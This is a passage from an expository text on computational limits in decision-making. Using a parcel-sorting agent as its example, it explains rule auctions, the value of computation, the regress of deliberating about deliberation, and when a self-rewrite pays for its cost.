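A BRIA follows only one rule in each round, but it has to run every active rule to collect the bids. It can limit this work by adding rules slowly. If it adds one rule each time the number of rounds doubles, it has about 20 rules after a million rounds. But it then doesn't add the fortieth rule, however good that rule is, until round 2⁴⁰, which takes nearly 350,000 years to reach at one parcel every ten seconds.

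Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if each rule takes O(g(t)) steps in round t, a BRIA can run in O(g(t) × q(t)) steps, where q(t) can grow as slowly as the designer likes but must grow without bound. An agent that tests all rules within a given time limit must itself be slower than that limit. Otherwise, one of the rules could calculate what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that rule and so would never test it, which violates the second requirement.

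The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the agent takes to do well. Suppose rule B begins to deliver 0.95 in round 93. The agent has just tested B, so it won't find out until about round 1,840, nearly five hours later for the sorter. After another failure, the wait would be about 20 times as long.

A BRIA aims only at the reward in the current round, which matters even more for a self-modifying agent. A rewrite that takes an hour and speeds up every later decision counts only as a loss in the round when the agent makes it. A designer could make each round last a week, so that the savings arrive before the round ends, but the agent would then learn only once a week. The auction also doesn't reward a rule for running quickly, because the agent runs all the active rules whichever one wins. And testing a rule means doing what it recommends, so the method is better suited to testing label readers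 than to testing movements that might break the sorter's arm.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with bounded optimality. Designers can build a BRIA for almost any list of rules, but it behaves sensibly only in the long run. A bounded optimal program does as well as possible from its first decision, but nobody knows how to find one in general. A designer could search for a good program by running a competition between rules and use bounded optimality to judge the result, though the early rounds may go badly.

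### Deciding how to decide

Each of these methods depends on choices that someone has to make beforehand, such as the programming language for Levin's search or the order in which a BRIA adds its rules. Making those choices well takes another procedure, which someone also has to choose.

Suppose the sorter stops reading labels for a while to look for a faster way to read them, and finds one almost at once. This works so well that it writes a routine for deciding when to look for faster methods. The routine uses some of the processor's time, so the sorter looks for a better routine and finds that too. It then starts work on a general method for improving such routines. Each step may have been worth the time it took, but parcels keep arriving every ten seconds, and the sorter isn't sorting them while it does this work.

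Russell and Subramanian make a related point about agents that try to choose the best sequence of computations for each decision. Choosing the sequence also takes time, and is often harder than making the decision itself. They propose finding the best program overall instead, which moves the regress from the agent to the designer.

Economists have studied the same regress. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser examined it in 1988, and in 1991 Barton Lipman identified conditions under which further deliberation about how to deliberate makes no difference to the choice. If a decision takes 100 units of computation, choosing how to make it takes 10, choosing how to choose takes 1, and so on, then all the levels together take only about 111 units. If every level takes 100 units, the total grows without limit. The regress is therefore harmless when each level is much easier than the one below it,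 but Russell and Subramanian argue that the next level is often harder.

An agent can also avoid adding levels by using one procedure for everything. The sorter could use the same routine to choose between belts, between label readers, and between methods for finding label readers. Improving the routine would then improve all these choices. But the sorter would also use the routine to judge whether to change it, so a blind spot in the routine could survive every review.

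Under any arrangement, a working agent leaves some of its parts unexamined at any given moment. Some researchers call the agent's foundations its *floor* and the quick habits that direct its thinking its *ceiling*. The sorter's floor includes the axioms in its proof checker. A change to them affects everything built on them, and Löb's theorem limits how far the sorter can justify them by proof. Its ceiling includes its habit of trying short programs first. Such habits are much safer to change, because the agent can soon tell from the results whether a new one works. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, improved this way. A neural network quickly suggested promising moves, a slower search examined them, and the results helped train the network.

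An ideal standard for decision-making would need a theory of good habits that is quick to apply. Otherwise the agent falls behind on checking its decisions. Suppose a parcel sorter has ten seconds per parcel, with two seconds to spare, and needs 20 seconds to check whether a quick decision was sensible. It can check only one decision in ten. It can use that sample to improve its habits, but it can't justify every decision at the time. Logical induction comes close to a universal method for learning which quick predictions to trust, but it is far too slow for this sorter.

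### When another computation is worth its cost

An agent needs a rule for when to stop computing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an act with an expected value. The *value of a computation* is the expected utility of the act the agent would choose afterwards, minus that of the act it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the delay. The agent keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

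Suppose the sorter gives an 80% chance to "north" for a smudged label. A scan that would settle the question raises the expected utility from 0.8 to 1, so it is worth 0.2 minus the utility lost to the delay. A weaker scan that would move the chance of "north" to either 90% or 60% would make the sorter's beliefs more accurate, but it has no value because the sorter would choose north either way.

Valuing computations one at a time can make an agent stop too early. If the weaker scan brings the chance down to 60%, a second scan might bring it down to 30%, and the sorter would then switch to south. The first scan has value only in combination with the second, so an agent that looks only one computation ahead never starts. It could consider pairs and longer sequences, but their number grows exponentially, and evaluating them also takes time. Russell and Wefald did part of this work in advance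 so that the agent can quickly estimate how a computation might change its choice.

The loss from delay may also be uncertain. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* points out that this loss depends on the stakes and urgency of the decision, and that a system may have to reason without knowing exactly how quickly the loss grows. A hospital's diagnostic program might have an hour for one patient and a minute for the next.

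Stopping early can be rational and still produce odd behaviour. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that loses a small amount of utility for each piece of evidence it processes. After enough evidence on one side, the expected benefit of processing another piece is smaller than this loss, so the agent ignores all later evidence. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can see the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions. A sorter that stopped testing a new reader after a run of early successes might likewise miss later failures.

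*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) uses the same reasoning to explain why people stick with what they have. Older professors at Harvard were less likely than new ones to join new health plans. Someone who is content with a plan may reasonably decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort, while a new professor has to study them anyway. Similarly, a self-modifying agent with a tolerable program may reasonably decide not to search for a better one.

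Halpern and Pass also put a value on better methods. Suppose a number worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination, and the agent has time to try only 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so its expected gain is less than a dollar. If someone tells it the first 20 digits, it has time to try every remaining combination and will open the safe. The usual calculation of the value of information gives those digits no value because they reveal nothing about the number in the safe, but they are worth almost $1,000,000 when the limit on computation is taken into account. A faster program can be valuable in the same way, even if it gives the agent no new facts.

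### When a rewrite pays for itself

Suppose a rewrite costs 10,000 units of computation to find, test and install, and cuts each later decision from 100 units to 60. It saves 40 units per decision, so it pays for itself after

10,000 / 40 = 250 decisions,

which takes the sorter about 42 minutes. If the sorter has only 200 parcels left, it loses 2,000 units on the rewrite. If it has 1,000 left, it gains 30,000.

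Further rewrites may be less worthwhile. Suppose each one uses another 10,000 units of computation and again cuts the work per decision by 40%. The second saves 24 units per decision, so it takes about 417 decisions to recover the computation it used. The third saves 14.4 units and takes about 694 decisions, and the fourth saves 8.6 and takes more than 1,150. With 1,000 parcels left, the sorter should make three rewrites and stop. If a faster sorter could also find rewrites with less computation, the fourth might still be worthwhile. Whether self-improvement remains worthwhile therefore depends on how the computation needed for the next rewrite changes, as well as on how much that rewrite saves.

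The calculation assumes that the sorter has a use for the units it saves. If it already answers before each parcel arrives and has nothing else to compute, deciding faster won't put more parcels on the right belt. If the sorter has to use all 10,000 units at once, it can't make the 100 decisions it could have made with them. Spreading the work over its spare time avoids this but delays the savings.

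The saving is the hardest number to estimate, because it usually depends on the result of a search that the sorter has not yet run. Suppose a search that uses 10,000 units has a 20% chance of producing the rewrite above and otherwise produces nothing. The expected saving is 8 units per decision, so the search needs 1,250 decisions to break even. With 1,000 parcels left, the expected net saving is 0.2 × 40,000 − 10,000 = −2,000 units, so the sorter should not begin the search.

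A preliminary study that uses little computation can reverse this conclusion. If 1,000 units were enough to find out whether the rewrite exists, the sorter would spend the full amount only when it did. The expected value would then be 0.2 × 30,000 − 1,000 = 5,000. But the sorter needs a basis for the 20% estimate, and it may have no record of similar searches. *ARCHES* notes that even the theory of logical induction provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks. The sorter could study its chances more carefully before the preliminary study, but this would bring the regress back.

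A designer can at least limit the computation lost by giving the search a fixed share of the processor, such as a tenth. At 100 units per decision, the sorter then finishes a 10,000-unit search after 900 parcels and, if the search succeeds, saves that many units within another 250 parcels. If the search fails, the sorter has never lost more than a tenth of its computing time. Nobody has shown that a tenth is the right share, and working out the right share would also take computation.
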